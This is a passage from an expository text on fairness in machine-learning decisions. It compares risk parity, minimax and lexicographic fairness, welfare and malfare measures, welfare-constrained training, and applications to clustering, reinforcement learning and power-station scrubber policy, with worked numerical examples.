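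Risk parity can also hide a difference in benefit. Suppose a bank gets 20 per cent of its decisions wrong for both the Blues and the Greens, but all its mistakes about Blues are undeserved approvals and all its mistakes about Greens are wrongful refusals. The risks are equal, but the average individual benefit is 1.2 for Blues and 0.8 for Greens.

### When the population changes

Enforcing risk parity may not improve accuracy, even where accuracy is what people want. Training data often contain too few members of some groups, and Maity and colleagues asked whether imposing parity on such data produces a more accurate model for the population that will use it. They assume that a given model has the same risk for each group in the training data as in that population, so that only the sizes of the groups differ.

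Suppose an ordinary face recognition model fails for 10 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority, and the best model with equal risks fails for 15 per cent of each. If the majority makes up 80 per cent of users, the ordinary model fails 14 per cent of the time, so parity makes the product slightly worse overall. If the majority makes up 60 per cent, the ordinary model fails 18 per cent of the time and parity is an improvement. The break-even share of the majority is

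$$\frac{R_{\text{minority}}-R_{\text{equal}}}{R_{\text{minority}}-R_{\text{majority}}}=\frac{30-15}{30-10}=75\%.$$

Here the first and last risks come from the ordinary model, and the middle one is the common risk under parity. If parity doesn't lower the minority's risk, the break-even share is zero or negative, and parity can't improve overall accuracy in any population.

Parity works best if the most accurate model for the real population already has equal group risks. Maity and colleagues prove that enforcing risk parity on the unrepresentative data then recovers that model, however badly the data misstate the groups' sizes. This is because a model with equal group risks has the same overall risk whatever the mix of groups, so a wrong mix doesn't change how such models compare. If developers instead equalise risk among people with the same true label, the result holds if the data have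 the right overall share of each label. Otherwise, parity can reduce accuracy even when the best model is fair.

Their experiments used this second kind of parity, as equalised odds. On COMPAS, with four groups formed by gender and race, they trained models on the ordinary data and tested them on a population with groups of equal size. Across 100 random splits, the constrained model was right 65.2 per cent of the time and the unconstrained one 63.4 per cent. When the test population had the same mix as the training data, the unconstrained model did better, with 66.8 per cent against 66.0. The pattern on Adult was the same, but each difference was only 0.4 percentage points.

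### Groups that are harder to predict

The assumption that the best model has equal risks is strong, because some groups may be harder to predict. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) split a group's risk into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain under the best possible predictor for that group alone, and the second is the extra loss from using a shared model that differs from that predictor. Better training can reduce only the second part. If the first part differs between groups, developers can equalise the risks only by collecting more informative data or by making some predictions worse than they need to be.

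Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease in a population that is 80 per cent Blue and 20 per cent Green. The available tests are less informative for Greens, and no model can get fewer than 30 per cent of their diagnoses wrong. The hospital can choose among three models:

| Model | Blues' risk | Greens' risk | Overall risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 36% | 13.6% | 28 points |
| Minimax | 12% | 30% | 15.6% | 18 points |
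| Equal risk | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The ordinary model has the lowest overall risk, mainly because it suits the Blues. The minimax model makes the highest group risk as low as possible. It raises the Blues' risk by 4 points and lowers the Greens' by 6, which many people would consider a fair trade-off. Equalizing risk raises the Blues' risk by another 18 points without lowering the Greens'. The hospital could equalize risk, for example, by taking the minimax model and reversing about 24 per cent of the Blues' diagnoses at random.

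Martinez and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If every group has the same risk c under a model, then c is also that model's highest group risk. The minimax model minimizes the highest group risk, so none of its groups can have a risk above c. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model as under any model with equal risks. If some equal-risk model is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model dominates it, then that model is itself minimax.

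Maity and colleagues' argument about changing populations therefore supports minimax fairness at least as well as risk parity. Since the minimax model is no worse than the risk-parity model for any group, its overall risk can't be higher in any mix of groups. When parity recovers the best model, that model is efficient and has equal risks, so minimax recovers it too.

With only two groups, the efficient model with the smallest risk gap is also the minimax model. With three groups, these can be different models. Suppose one model has group risks of 10, 28 and 30 per cent and another has 20, 20 and 32 per cent. The second has the smaller gap, but the first has the lower worst-group risk. The second may still be efficient, because the middle group's risk is lower under it.

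The same argument applies when the loss is in money. Suppose a bakery can sell exactly 100 loaves a day in a Blue neighbourhood and either 80 or 120 in a Green one, but can't predict which. A loaf costs $1 to bake and sells for $3, and customers value it at $4. The bakery's forecast for the Greens is off by 20 loaves on average. To make its forecasts for the Blues equally inaccurate, it could bake 80 loaves for them on half of all days and 120 on the other half. Profit would fall by an average of $30 a day and the Blue customers' surplus by $10, while the Greens would get the same bread as before.

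### Evidence from real data

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, compared the two approaches on 4,904 COMPAS records, with groups formed by race and sex. Under their minimax model, the highest group error was about 32.5 per cent and some groups had errors as low as 29.5 per cent. Equalising the errors gave every group an error between 38 and 39 per cent, so all of them did worse, including the group that had been worst off. Both methods used the same type of classifier, but the researchers measured these errors on the training data, and part of the difference may reflect how well each training method worked.

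In data on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, equality made the predictions for autumn and winter worse and left those for spring and summer unchanged, a result closer to the hospital example.

Martinez and colleagues tried a harder problem, predicting from clinical notes whether intensive care patients would die. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome. They included the outcome because an ordinary model performed particularly badly for the patients who died.

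| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Trained on equal samples from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The last row shows levelling down in practice. The adjustment narrowed the gap by almost 6 points, but it lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 and the worst group gained nothing. The minimax model also lowered overall accuracy, by 13 points, and a ward that acted on its predictions would have to deal with many more mistakes. Because the comparison groups patients by outcome, it tests something closer to equalised odds than to plain risk parity.

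The effects can be much smaller. On the Adult dataset, the minimax version of a logistic regression raised accuracy for men from 80.5 to 81.0 per cent and lowered it for women from 92.3 to 91.9.

### How much accuracy to give up

A developer who thinks the minimax model raises overall risk too much can choose a compromise. Diana and colleagues cap every group's risk and look for the model with the lowest overall risk under that cap. In the hospital example, a cap of 36 per cent allows the ordinary model and a cap of 30 requires the minimax one. With a cap of 33, the hospital could choose between those two models at random for each patient. The risks would then be 10 per cent for Blues, 33 for Greens and 14.6 overall.

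Plotting the lowest overall risk for every cap gives a fairness–accuracy frontier. A model on the frontier can be made fairer only by making it less accurate, and vice versa. In the hospital example, the equal-risk model is far from the frontier, because the minimax model has the same worst-group risk and about half the overall risk.

The shape of the frontier matters more than its end points. Diana and colleagues plotted one for COMPAS by capping the share of people in each group who would not reoffend but whom the model wrongly marks as future offenders. (The paper calls these false positives, but they are false negatives where label 1 is favourable.) The most accurate model wrongly marked about 37 per cent of those who would not reoffend in the worst-affected group. With a cap of 5 per cent, overall error was 39 per cent, and lowering the cap to zero raised it to 44 per cent. A pure minimax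 rule would require a cap of zero despite the extra error, because a model can avoid all mistakes of this kind by marking nobody as a future offender.

To find a minimax model, Diana and colleagues set up a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted risk, the regulator increases the weights of groups with high risks, and the learner trains again. The final model picks at random among the models from all rounds. With four groups and losses between 0 and 1, about 6,900 rounds guarantee a worst-group risk within one percentage point of the optimum. The guarantee assumes the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most yes-or-no classifiers.

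All of these risks are estimates, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) gives a bound on their error. For a fixed model and two groups, the error in each group's risk is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 14.8 percentage points with 100 people per group, 4.7 points with 1,000 and 1.5 points with 10,000. The bound is cautious, so typical errors are smaller. But the errors can be larger when the developer has chosen the model using the same data. The smallest group, which is often the one the developer most wants to protect, usually has the least certain risk.

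### The second-worst group

Minimax fairness places no requirement on the groups that are not worst off. Suppose one model has group risks of 30, 25 and 10 per cent and another has 30, 15 and 12. Both may have the lowest possible worst-group risk. Diana and colleagues' first paper broke such ties by overall accuracy. Their second, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), repeats the minimax step. Among the models with the lowest possible worst-group risk, it chooses those with the lowest second-highest risk, then those with the lowest third-highest, and so on. This rule selects the second model, because its second-highest risk is 15 per cent rather than 25.

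The rule is sensitive to small errors in estimating the lowest possible worst-group risk. The paper illustrates this weakness with two models and three groups. With numbers added, the first model has risks of 50, 50 and 0 per cent, and the second has 52, 0 and 50. Only the first is minimax, so the rule selects it. Suppose the developer overestimates and sets the limit at 51 per cent instead of 50. Choosing between the models at random for each person, with equal probability, then gives risks of 51, 25 and 25. The one-point error halves the second-highest risk and raises the lowest from 0 to 25.

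Diana and colleagues deal with this by defining an approximate version of the rule that allows for small errors at every stage. They also replace the limit on the second-highest risk with a limit on the combined risk of any two groups, and do the same for later groups, which makes the optimisation easier. Their definition makes the rule usable but doesn't settle whether the exact answer was a good one. I would rather have risks of 51, 25 and 25 than 50, 50 and 0. Giving absolute priority to the worst-off group means refusing to raise its risk by one point even if that would halve another group's.

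### Between the average and the worst group

A less absolute rule gives extra weight to groups with high risks without ignoring everyone else. Williamson and Menon borrow such rules from finance, where investors want to limit large losses as well as average ones. They call a rule for combining group risks a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms. Four are fairly technical: the measure scales with the risks, goes up by a constant if every risk does, depends only on how the risks are distributed, and never jumps upwards in the limit. The other three have more to do with fairness:

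- Aversity: the measure is higher than the average risk whenever the groups' risks differ.
- Convexity: averaging two patterns of group risk never gives a worse result than the average of their two scores.
- Monotonicity: the measure never falls when some groups' risks rise and no group's risk falls.

Monotonicity excludes any rule that rewards levelling down. A common training method, for instance, minimises the overall risk plus λ times the gap between groups. In the hospital example, this gives 15.6 + 18λ for the minimax model and 30 for the equal-risk model, so the hospital would choose equal risk whenever λ is above 0.8. (Williamson and Menon reject a similar penalty, based on the standard deviation, for failing convexity. But the standard deviation is convex, and the axiom that such a penalty can break is monotonicity.)

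Williamson and Menon's main example is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If we assign everyone their group's risk, CVaR at level q is the average risk among the worst-off fraction 1 − q of the population. With four equally large groups and risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, CVaR is 25 per cent at q = 0, 35 per cent at q = 0.5 and 40 per cent at q = 0.75 or above. Raising q therefore moves CVaR from the average risk to the worst group's risk, which they describe as moving from Harsanyi's principle to Rawls's. They cite an experiment by Traub and colleagues (2005) in which a principle between the two best described people's attitudes.

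*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to apply to unequal groups. CVaR is the highest average risk that reweighting the groups can produce when no group's weight exceeds 1/(1 − q) times its share of the population. At q = 0.7, the Greens' weight can rise from 20 to 67 per cent, which gives the ordinary model a CVaR of 0.67 × 36 + 0.33 × 8 = 26.7 per cent.

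When Williamson and Menon trained models on the Adult dataset with levels from 0.1 to 0.9, higher levels narrowed the difference in average loss between men and women but raised the average loss overall. They measured both with the loss used in training, so the result doesn't directly describe error rates. Dentcheva and Tian, whose training method reduced inequality within groups, also build on this family of measures.

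Cousins starts from welfare economics instead and defines "malfare", a measure of overall harm. The axioms are nearly the same as those for welfare functions, except that the transfer principle is reversed because the quantities are harms. If we also require malfare to be in the same units as the risks, and to equal the common risk when all groups have the same one, the only possible formula is

$$M_s=\Big(\sum_g p_g R_g^{\,s}\Big)^{1/s}, \qquad s\ge 1.$$

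Here p is a group's share of the population and R is its risk. At s = 1 this is the average risk, and as s grows it approaches the worst-group risk.

The exponent s determines inequality aversion, with s − 1 playing the role that ε plays for benefits. If the Greens' risk is k times the Blues', a small reduction in a Green's risk counts k^(s−1) times as much as the same reduction for a Blue. The corresponding factor for benefits was k^ε. No single value of ε corresponds to CVaR, because CVaR does not penalize inequality between two groups that are both in the worst-off part of the population and gives no weight to a group outside that part.

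| Measure | Ordinary | Minimax | Equal risk | Implied inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 13.6% | 15.6% | 30% | 0 |
| Malfare, s = 2 | 17.6% | 17.2% | 30% | 1 |
| CVaR, q = 0.7 | 26.7% | 24.0% | 30% | 0 within the worst-off 30%, infinite across its boundary |
| Worst-group risk | 36% | 30% | 30% | infinite |

The minimax model scores best on malfare once s is above about 1.8, and on CVaR once q is above 0.5. The equal-risk model never scores better than the minimax model on either measure, and it ties only when the worst-off alone count. In the three-group example, with s = 2 and equally large groups, malfare is 40.8 per cent for risks of 50, 50 and 0 and 35.8 per cent for risks of 51, 25 and 25, so even modest inequality aversion reverses the lexicographic ranking.

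Group sizes still matter. If the Greens were 1 per cent of the population, the ordinary model would have lower malfare at s = 2. A developer who wants to protect a small group can raise s or give every group the same weight. With equal weights, the minimax model has lower malfare even at s = 1, at 21 per cent compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary model.

Cousins proves that malfare is not simply a welfare function with the sign changed, except at the two extremes of average risk and worst-group risk. Suppose two equally large groups have risks of 2 and 20 per cent under one model and 12 per cent each under another. Malfare with s = 2 is 14.2 per cent for the first model and 12 per cent for the second, so the equal model is better. A welfare function with ε = 1, applied to the groups' accuracy, ranks the models by the product of the two accuracies. This is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 for the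 first and 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 for the second, so the unequal model is better. The rankings differ because a risk of 20 per cent is ten times a risk of 2 per cent, while an accuracy of 98 per cent is only about 1.2 times an accuracy of 80 per cent. The between-group index depended in the same way on whether one counted benefits or losses.

Cousins prefers malfare for machine learning because many losses have no upper limit, so subtracting them from a constant doesn't always give a positive benefit. Malfare is also easier to estimate, because its error is never larger than the largest error in any group's estimated risk. A welfare function such as the product of benefits can change sharply when one group's benefit is close to zero. These are good reasons to use malfare when people care about the loss itself, but for loans it has the same problem as every other measure based on prediction loss.

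### The case for equal risk

A regulator may still have reason to choose equal risk, because the proof that minimax is at least as good for every group takes the data and the range of possible models as fixed, and the developer usually chose both. If the hospital's tests work badly for Greens because the manufacturer tried them mainly on Blues, the figure of 30 per cent is a result of earlier neglect. Under a minimax rule the hospital already complies and has no further reason to improve. Under a rule of equal risk it must either pay for better tests or misdiagnose Blues on purpose, and few hospitals would choose the second. This argument works only if better data are obtainable and the regulator allows time to obtain them, since otherwise the hospital can comply only by misdiagnosing Blues.

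Equal risk is also easier for an outside auditor to check than a minimax rule, which, like maximin for benefits, requires the auditor to know the alternatives. A developer can always say that a group is hard to predict, and the auditor may be unable to test the claim.

How accurate scores are for one group relative to another sometimes matters in itself. If landlords choose tenants by credit score, more accurate scores for reliable Blues can make it harder for reliable Greens to get the same flats, even though the Greens' scores are no worse than before. The minimax proof leaves out this harm because it assumes that only a group's own risk affects its interests. Diagnosis does not involve this competition, because a correct result for one patient does not make other patients worse off.

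Finally, all of these measures, like the individual benefit, rely on the labels being correct. Martinez and colleagues consider only problems where discrimination has not affected the labels. If it has, neither equal risk nor minimax will reveal it.

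## Building or choosing a model by these criteria

Once a bank has chosen its benefit values, it can use them to pick among models it already has, to adjust one of those models, or to train a new one. The options differ mainly in the data they require:

| Procedure | Data it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank finished models | Decisions, true labels and benefit values | The best available model may still be poor |
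| Move the cutoffs | The same, plus each person's score | The model still ranks people in the same order |
| Train with a constraint | Training data and control over the training | The benefit must be a simple function of the prediction |
| Optimise welfare directly | Estimates of how each decision changes people's welfare | Some comparable people must have received different decisions |

Ranking models takes little enough work to try first, preferably on data that was not used to train them. When Heidari and colleagues ranked five types of model on COMPAS, they split the data into 20 parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other 19.

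Moving a cutoff takes little more work. It can correct a model that refuses too many people, but not one that ranks the wrong people highest. If every Green who would default has a higher score than every Green who would repay, no cutoff can approve those who would repay without also approving those who would default.

Direct optimisation requires knowing what would happen to people under each possible decision. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews how economists approach this problem. One standard method uses past data to estimate the average welfare under each policy, then picks the policy with the highest estimate. It assumes that people with the same recorded features received their decisions as if by chance, and that everyone had some chance of either decision. The second assumption fails if past decisions followed a fixed cutoff.

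Economists judge such methods by their regret, which is the welfare lost by following the method's recommendation instead of the best policy. As Opocher points out, the usual guarantees concern average regret over many hypothetical samples. A policymaker can't learn from them how good the recommendation from the actual sample is.

### A floor on average welfare

Heidari and colleagues train with a constraint, minimising prediction loss subject to a floor on average welfare:

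$$\min_h\; L(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\;\ge\;\tau.$$

Here L is the prediction loss of model h, b is each person's benefit under that model, τ is the floor, and the inequality aversion ε lies between 0 and 1. The constraint is easier to interpret as requiring the equally distributed equivalent to be at least τ^(1/(1 − ε)). For example, with ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, the equivalent must be at least 0.81.

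In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of a person's features, θ·x, and the benefit is the prediction minus the true value plus 1. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i+1)^{1-\varepsilon}\ge\tau n.$$

This problem is convex, so a computer that keeps improving the solution in small steps can't get stuck at one that is only locally best. The argument has four steps:

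1. The squared error is a convex function of the weights θ.
2. Each benefit is linear in θ, so averaging two sets of weights averages everyone's benefits.
3. Raising benefits to a power between 0 and 1 is a concave operation, which means that the result for an average is at least the average of the results. For instance, the square root of 1.04 (the average of 0.64 and 1.44) is 1.02, while the two square roots average 1.
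4. If two sets of weights both meet the floor, any mixture of them therefore meets it too, and the permitted solutions form a single region without gaps or dents.

Heidari and colleagues present their method as the first computationally feasible way to limit inequality among individuals, but for regression a developer could also cap the Atkinson index directly. Keeping the index below c means keeping the equally distributed equivalent above (1 − c) times the average benefit, and this condition is also convex. A welfare floor has the advantage that a developer cannot meet it by levelling down.

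Yes-or-no decisions are harder because they jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, which breaks step 2. Heidari and colleagues therefore apply the floor to a rescaled version of the model's scores. They also fix the length of θ at 1, because more extreme scores could otherwise raise measured welfare without changing any decision. This condition is not convex, since the average of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so the proof for regression doesn't cover their classification method. Requiring a length of at most 1 would fix this. A floor on scores doesn't guarantee the same floor on what people actually receive, so a developer should also recalculate welfare from the final decisions.

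### What happened as the floor rose

Heidari and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on two data sets. In their version of COMPAS, which had 5,278 defendants, they compared Black defendants with white defendants. In Communities and Crime, which had 1,994 American communities, they compared communities where most residents were not white with the others. The model for these communities used 101 features to predict violent crime per head, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values meant less crime.

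| As the floor rose | COMPAS | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Accuracy fell | Squared error rose |
| Atkinson index | Fell | Fell |
| Group gap in wrongful refusals, or in predictions that were too low | Fell to zero | Fell to zero |
| Group gap in wrongful approvals, or in predictions that were too high | Fell to zero | Fell, but not to zero |
| Group gap in average decision or prediction | Fell to zero | Fell, then climbed back |
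| Intercept | Rose | Rose |

A higher ε made inequality fall faster but also cost more accuracy.

These results are less encouraging than they look because of the intercept, the constant that a model adds to everyone's score. If the intercept is high enough, the model gives every defendant a favourable prediction. Nobody is then wrongly refused, and the gaps between groups disappear because the model no longer distinguishes between people.

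For regression, Heidari and colleagues prove this in a special case. If a linear model can predict every true value exactly and τ is above 1, the best solution only adds the same constant to each prediction, so the gap between the groups' average predictions doesn't change. With ε = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, the constant is 1.1² − 1 = 0.21.

Adding a constant also lowers any scale-invariant index, which probably explains at least part of the fall in inequality on the crime data.

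On COMPAS, the floor raised the intercept and also changed the effect of being male, which at first lowered a defendant's score but raised it once the floor was high enough. The welfare function gives extra weight to people with low benefits, so it can shift favourable predictions towards people the original model tended to refuse.

### Why the best model may approve everyone

The rising intercept is a mild form of a more general failure, which Speicher and colleagues illustrate with people whom no model can tell apart. Suppose 30 per cent of them merit approval. Using the individual benefit, the options include:

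| Share approved at random | Correct decisions | GE₂ | Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.214 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.234 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.210 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.036 | 1.66 |

Approving everyone is best on both inequality and welfare, but it is the least accurate option in the table. If only 1 per cent of people merited approval, it would still be best on both, even though 99 per cent of its decisions would be wrong.

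Universal approval gives the highest welfare because every approval adds 1 to an individual's benefit and the bank's losses do not count. This would be true even if a perfect predictor were available.

Approving everyone also results in lower inequality, but for a different reason. If the bank refuses everyone, deserving applicants have a benefit of 0 and the rest have 1. If it approves everyone, deserving applicants have 1 and the rest have 2. The difference is one unit in both cases, but it is much smaller relative to the average benefit when the bank approves everyone.

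The same problem appears in the example of the ten people. Approving all of them gives a GE₂ of 0.056, compared with 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2. Yet approving everyone doesn't even equalize benefit across the groups, since their average benefits become 1.5, 1.75 and 1.25.

Speicher and colleagues also found this pattern in real data. They ranked people by their predicted chance of having a favourable label and refused a growing share, starting with the lowest-ranked. For a hypothetical perfect predictor, inequality fell to zero when it refused exactly the undeserving, who made up 75 per cent of people in the Adult dataset and 45 per cent in COMPAS. For the three real models, inequality rose as they refused more people, so it was lowest when they refused nobody.

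A sufficiently accurate model can avoid this. If half of all applicants merit approval and the model's mistakes are evenly split between wrongful approvals and refusals, an error rate below 11 per cent gives less inequality than universal approval. On the Atkinson index with ε = 0.5, a model does better than universal approval if its error rate is below about 5 per cent, so Heidari and colleagues overstate when they list universal approval as the rule that minimises the index whenever perfect prediction is impossible. Few models of lending or reoffending come close to a 5 per cent error rate.

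### Budgets, costs to others and accuracy floors

When places are limited, the cleanest remedy is a budget, meaning a fixed number of approvals. Chen, Hooker and Leben assumed one in their selection rule. Fixing the number of approvals also fixes the average individual benefit, so the bank can raise welfare or reduce inequality only by making fewer mistakes.

Many decisions have no natural budget. A court could release every defendant, and a large bank could lend to almost anyone for a while. In such cases, the objective should include harm to other people. Suppose a bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default. Lending to the group in which 30 per cent would repay costs the bank an average of 1.1 units per applicant. If the objective is total individual benefit plus w times the bank's profit, each approval adds 1 − 1.1w, so under the best rule the bank refuses the whole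 group once w is above 0.91. Somebody has to justify the value of w, but leaving out the bank's profit is equivalent to setting w to zero.

The problem may also lie in the benefit function. If the benefit is the change in credit score from Liu and colleagues' lending simulation, approving the whole group lowers its average score by 82.5 points. Maximizing welfare would then mean refusing these loans, even with no budget limit and no weight on the bank's interests.

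An accuracy floor seems the simplest remedy, and Speicher and colleagues propose minimising inequality subject to one. (Their formula mistakenly sets a minimum loss instead of a maximum.) In the 30 per cent example, a floor of 60 per cent accuracy lets the bank approve at most a quarter of applicants at random. This rules out approving everyone, but the least unequal remaining option is to approve nobody, because the first few random approvals raise inequality before further ones lower it. Maximising welfare under the same floor would lead the bank to approve a quarter of applicants.

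The method of Heidari and colleagues minimises loss while requiring welfare to reach a minimum, τ, so it avoids both extremes when τ is moderate. If τ is too high, the model again approves everyone. A developer should therefore plot the approval rate, welfare and accuracy against τ.

### Clustering by welfare

Researchers have since applied welfare objectives to other kinds of algorithm. One is clustering, which divides people among a small number of centres, such as pupils among schools. The most common fairness rule for clustering requires each cluster to contain every group in roughly its overall proportion. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, show that this rule can hurt every group. If Blue and Green pupils live in areas far apart, the rule sends many pupils from both groups to distant schools, and a more mixed school may not be worth the very long journey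 for either group.

Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, let the two considerations compete. They measure a group's disutility as

$$D_g=\frac{\lambda\times(\text{total distance})+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{total imbalance})}{\text{number of people in the group}}.$$

Suppose Greens are half of all pupils but only 30 per cent of a school with 200 pupils. With no tolerance for imbalance, that school adds 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the Greens' total. The weight λ sets how much distance matters compared with imbalance, so measuring journeys in miles instead of kilometres would require a different λ.

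Zhang and colleagues minimise either the highest group disutility or the sum over groups. Finding the exact optimum is too slow for large problems, so their algorithm chooses the centres with an existing method, solves a linear program that may split one person between several centres, and then rounds the result so that each person is assigned to one centre. If the existing method's loss is at most a times the optimum, the final loss is at most (2 + a) times the optimum when loss is proportional to distance, and (6 + 4a) times when it is proportional to squared distance. There is also an additional error, which shrinks as the number of people grows.

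In tests with 4 to 15 centres and λ = 0.5, the algorithm for the worst-off group beat all three alternatives on three data sets, while the algorithm for the sum only matched the best alternative. Both comparisons used the objectives that these two algorithms minimise, which gave them an advantage. The data were records such as incomes and credit card accounts, where a long distance means that the centre represents a person poorly. It's much less clear what that person loses than what a child loses by having a long journey to school.

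### Generalised Gini welfare

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose a series of actions by rewarding it for their results. When the actions affect several parties, a single total reward can hide the fact that one of them gets nothing. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the benefits from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight:

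$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,b_{(i)},\qquad b_{(1)}\le\cdots\le b_{(n)},\quad w_1>\cdots>w_n>0.$$

Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest benefit gives maximin. With weights of (2n − 2i + 1)/n², the function equals the average benefit multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient.

The best next action depends on what people have already received. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.8 to the worse-off person's benefit and 0.2 to the better-off person's, and Ann has received 10 units and Ben none. The system can now give Ben 10 units or give each of them 5. If we count only the new units, the even split scores 5 and giving them all to Ben scores 2. If we count past units too, giving all the new units to Ben leaves both people with 10 and scores 10, while the even split leaves Ann with 15 and Ben with 5 and scores 7. A system therefore needs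 a record of past benefits to choose well.

Randomness can also raise the score. If Ann and Ben both want a single indivisible unit, giving it to either one scores 0.2. A coin toss gives each an expected half unit, which scores 0.5. This improvement applies only before the toss, since one of them still ends up with nothing.

Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of their method in simulations of wildlife conservation, resource gathering and online advertising. All three had higher welfare scores than the existing methods, and the version that used both a record of past rewards and random choices generally did best. The parties in these simulations were two species, three kinds of resource and seven products, so the results show that the function is practical to optimise but provide little evidence about fairness to people.

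Retraining a large system is expensive, so Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, try to adjust the choices of one that is already trained. A small additional network estimates how much each action would add to welfare, and the system becomes more likely to choose actions with high estimates. The method requires access to the system's action probabilities and a separate reward for each party.

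Steering worked well in the wildlife simulation, where it raised the population of the rarer species. In a farming simulation with four crops, the results were much weaker:

| System | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Steered | 804 | 0.03 |
| Retrained for Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |

Steering increased the total but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. Retraining helped that crop but reduced the total considerably. These results are for one learning algorithm. With the other two, even retraining left the worst-off crop near zero.

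### Scrubbers on power stations

In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) optimise welfare directly, using real health data. They ask which of 459 American coal-fired power stations should have scrubbers, devices that remove at least 90 per cent of sulphur dioxide emissions. Wind carries the pollution across many communities, so a scrubber can't benefit one group alone. They combine a model of air movements with data on mortality among 2.2 million older people on Medicare in 35,036 postal areas. They define the high-poverty group as the quarter of areas where the largest share of these people are also eligible for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes.

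The fair rule minimised the difference between the two groups' average benefits within a budget, considering only policies that were approximately Pareto efficient. Compared with maximising total welfare, this rule reduced the disparity but prevented fewer deaths overall, and the low-poverty group in particular benefited less. Pareto efficiency does not prevent this, because one efficient policy can give a group much less than another.

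Kim and colleagues then required the low-poverty group to do at least as well as it did under welfare maximisation with 20 per cent of the money needed to equip every station. To meet this requirement, the fair rule needed 30 per cent. To match the group's benefit under welfare maximisation with 50 per cent, it needed 60 per cent. Equipping every station would cost about $48.8 billion, so the extra 10 percentage points in each case came to about $4.9 billion. The study mostly tested budgets in steps of that size, so a smaller increase may be enough.

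The minimum also made the disparity larger than it was under the fair rule alone. A government could reasonably decide that the same billions would do more good elsewhere, especially since the minimum protected the group that already benefited more. The estimates assume that health effects are proportional to exposure and that the costs are known. The study gives no margin of error for the recommended policies.

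### Choosing the inequality aversion

A developer rarely has to settle on an exact value of ε. For the bank with four lending policies, applying the welfare function to the two groups' average benefits gives:

| Inequality aversion | Best policy | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| About 0.25 to 3.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Above about 3.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the middle range, if Ann has twice Ben's benefit, a small gain for Ben counts about 1.2 to 11 times as much as the same gain for Ann. Most people's views probably lie within those limits, so most people could agree on policy 3 while disagreeing about ε. The bank should ask stakeholders how much more Ben's gain should count before showing them which policy each answer leads to.

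The loss in total welfare from greater equality is also worth plotting, because it may be small. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies algorithms that advise people on how to reverse an unfavourable decision when the providers of help have limited capacity. In a test on COMPAS, moving from no inequality aversion to strong inequality aversion lowered total welfare by only 3.4 per cent. The loss could easily be much larger on a different data set.

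The form of the welfare function matters too. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) compares three families that all range from utilitarian to egalitarian. Power means, which include the equally distributed equivalent, double when every benefit doubles, so they suit loan amounts. Kolm functions rise by one unit when every benefit does, so they are better suited to the individual benefit, D − Y + 1, because changing its arbitrary constant can't change the ranking of models. Gini functions weight people by their rank.

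A fixed ε may also be wrong if circumstances change. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) lets the aversion depend on the overall level of welfare and uses ventilator allocation as an example. If aversion rises with welfare, a hospital prioritizes equality in ordinary times but switches to the patients most likely to survive once ventilators become scarce enough. If aversion falls as welfare rises, the hospital gives the worst-off more weight in a crisis. Both assumptions are coherent, and a hospital should choose between them before the crisis.

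### Whether to use group membership

A developer can use group membership to test a model, to train it, or as an input to each decision. Testing for equal benefit always requires data on group membership, and training may require it even if the finished model doesn't use it. For example, a bank can search for a single cutoff that narrows the gap between Blues and Greens, then apply that cutoff without asking who is Blue. If the bank uses a separate cutoff for each group, it needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The law may treat these uses differently, and it varies by country and type of decision, so a developer should check whether each use is legal.

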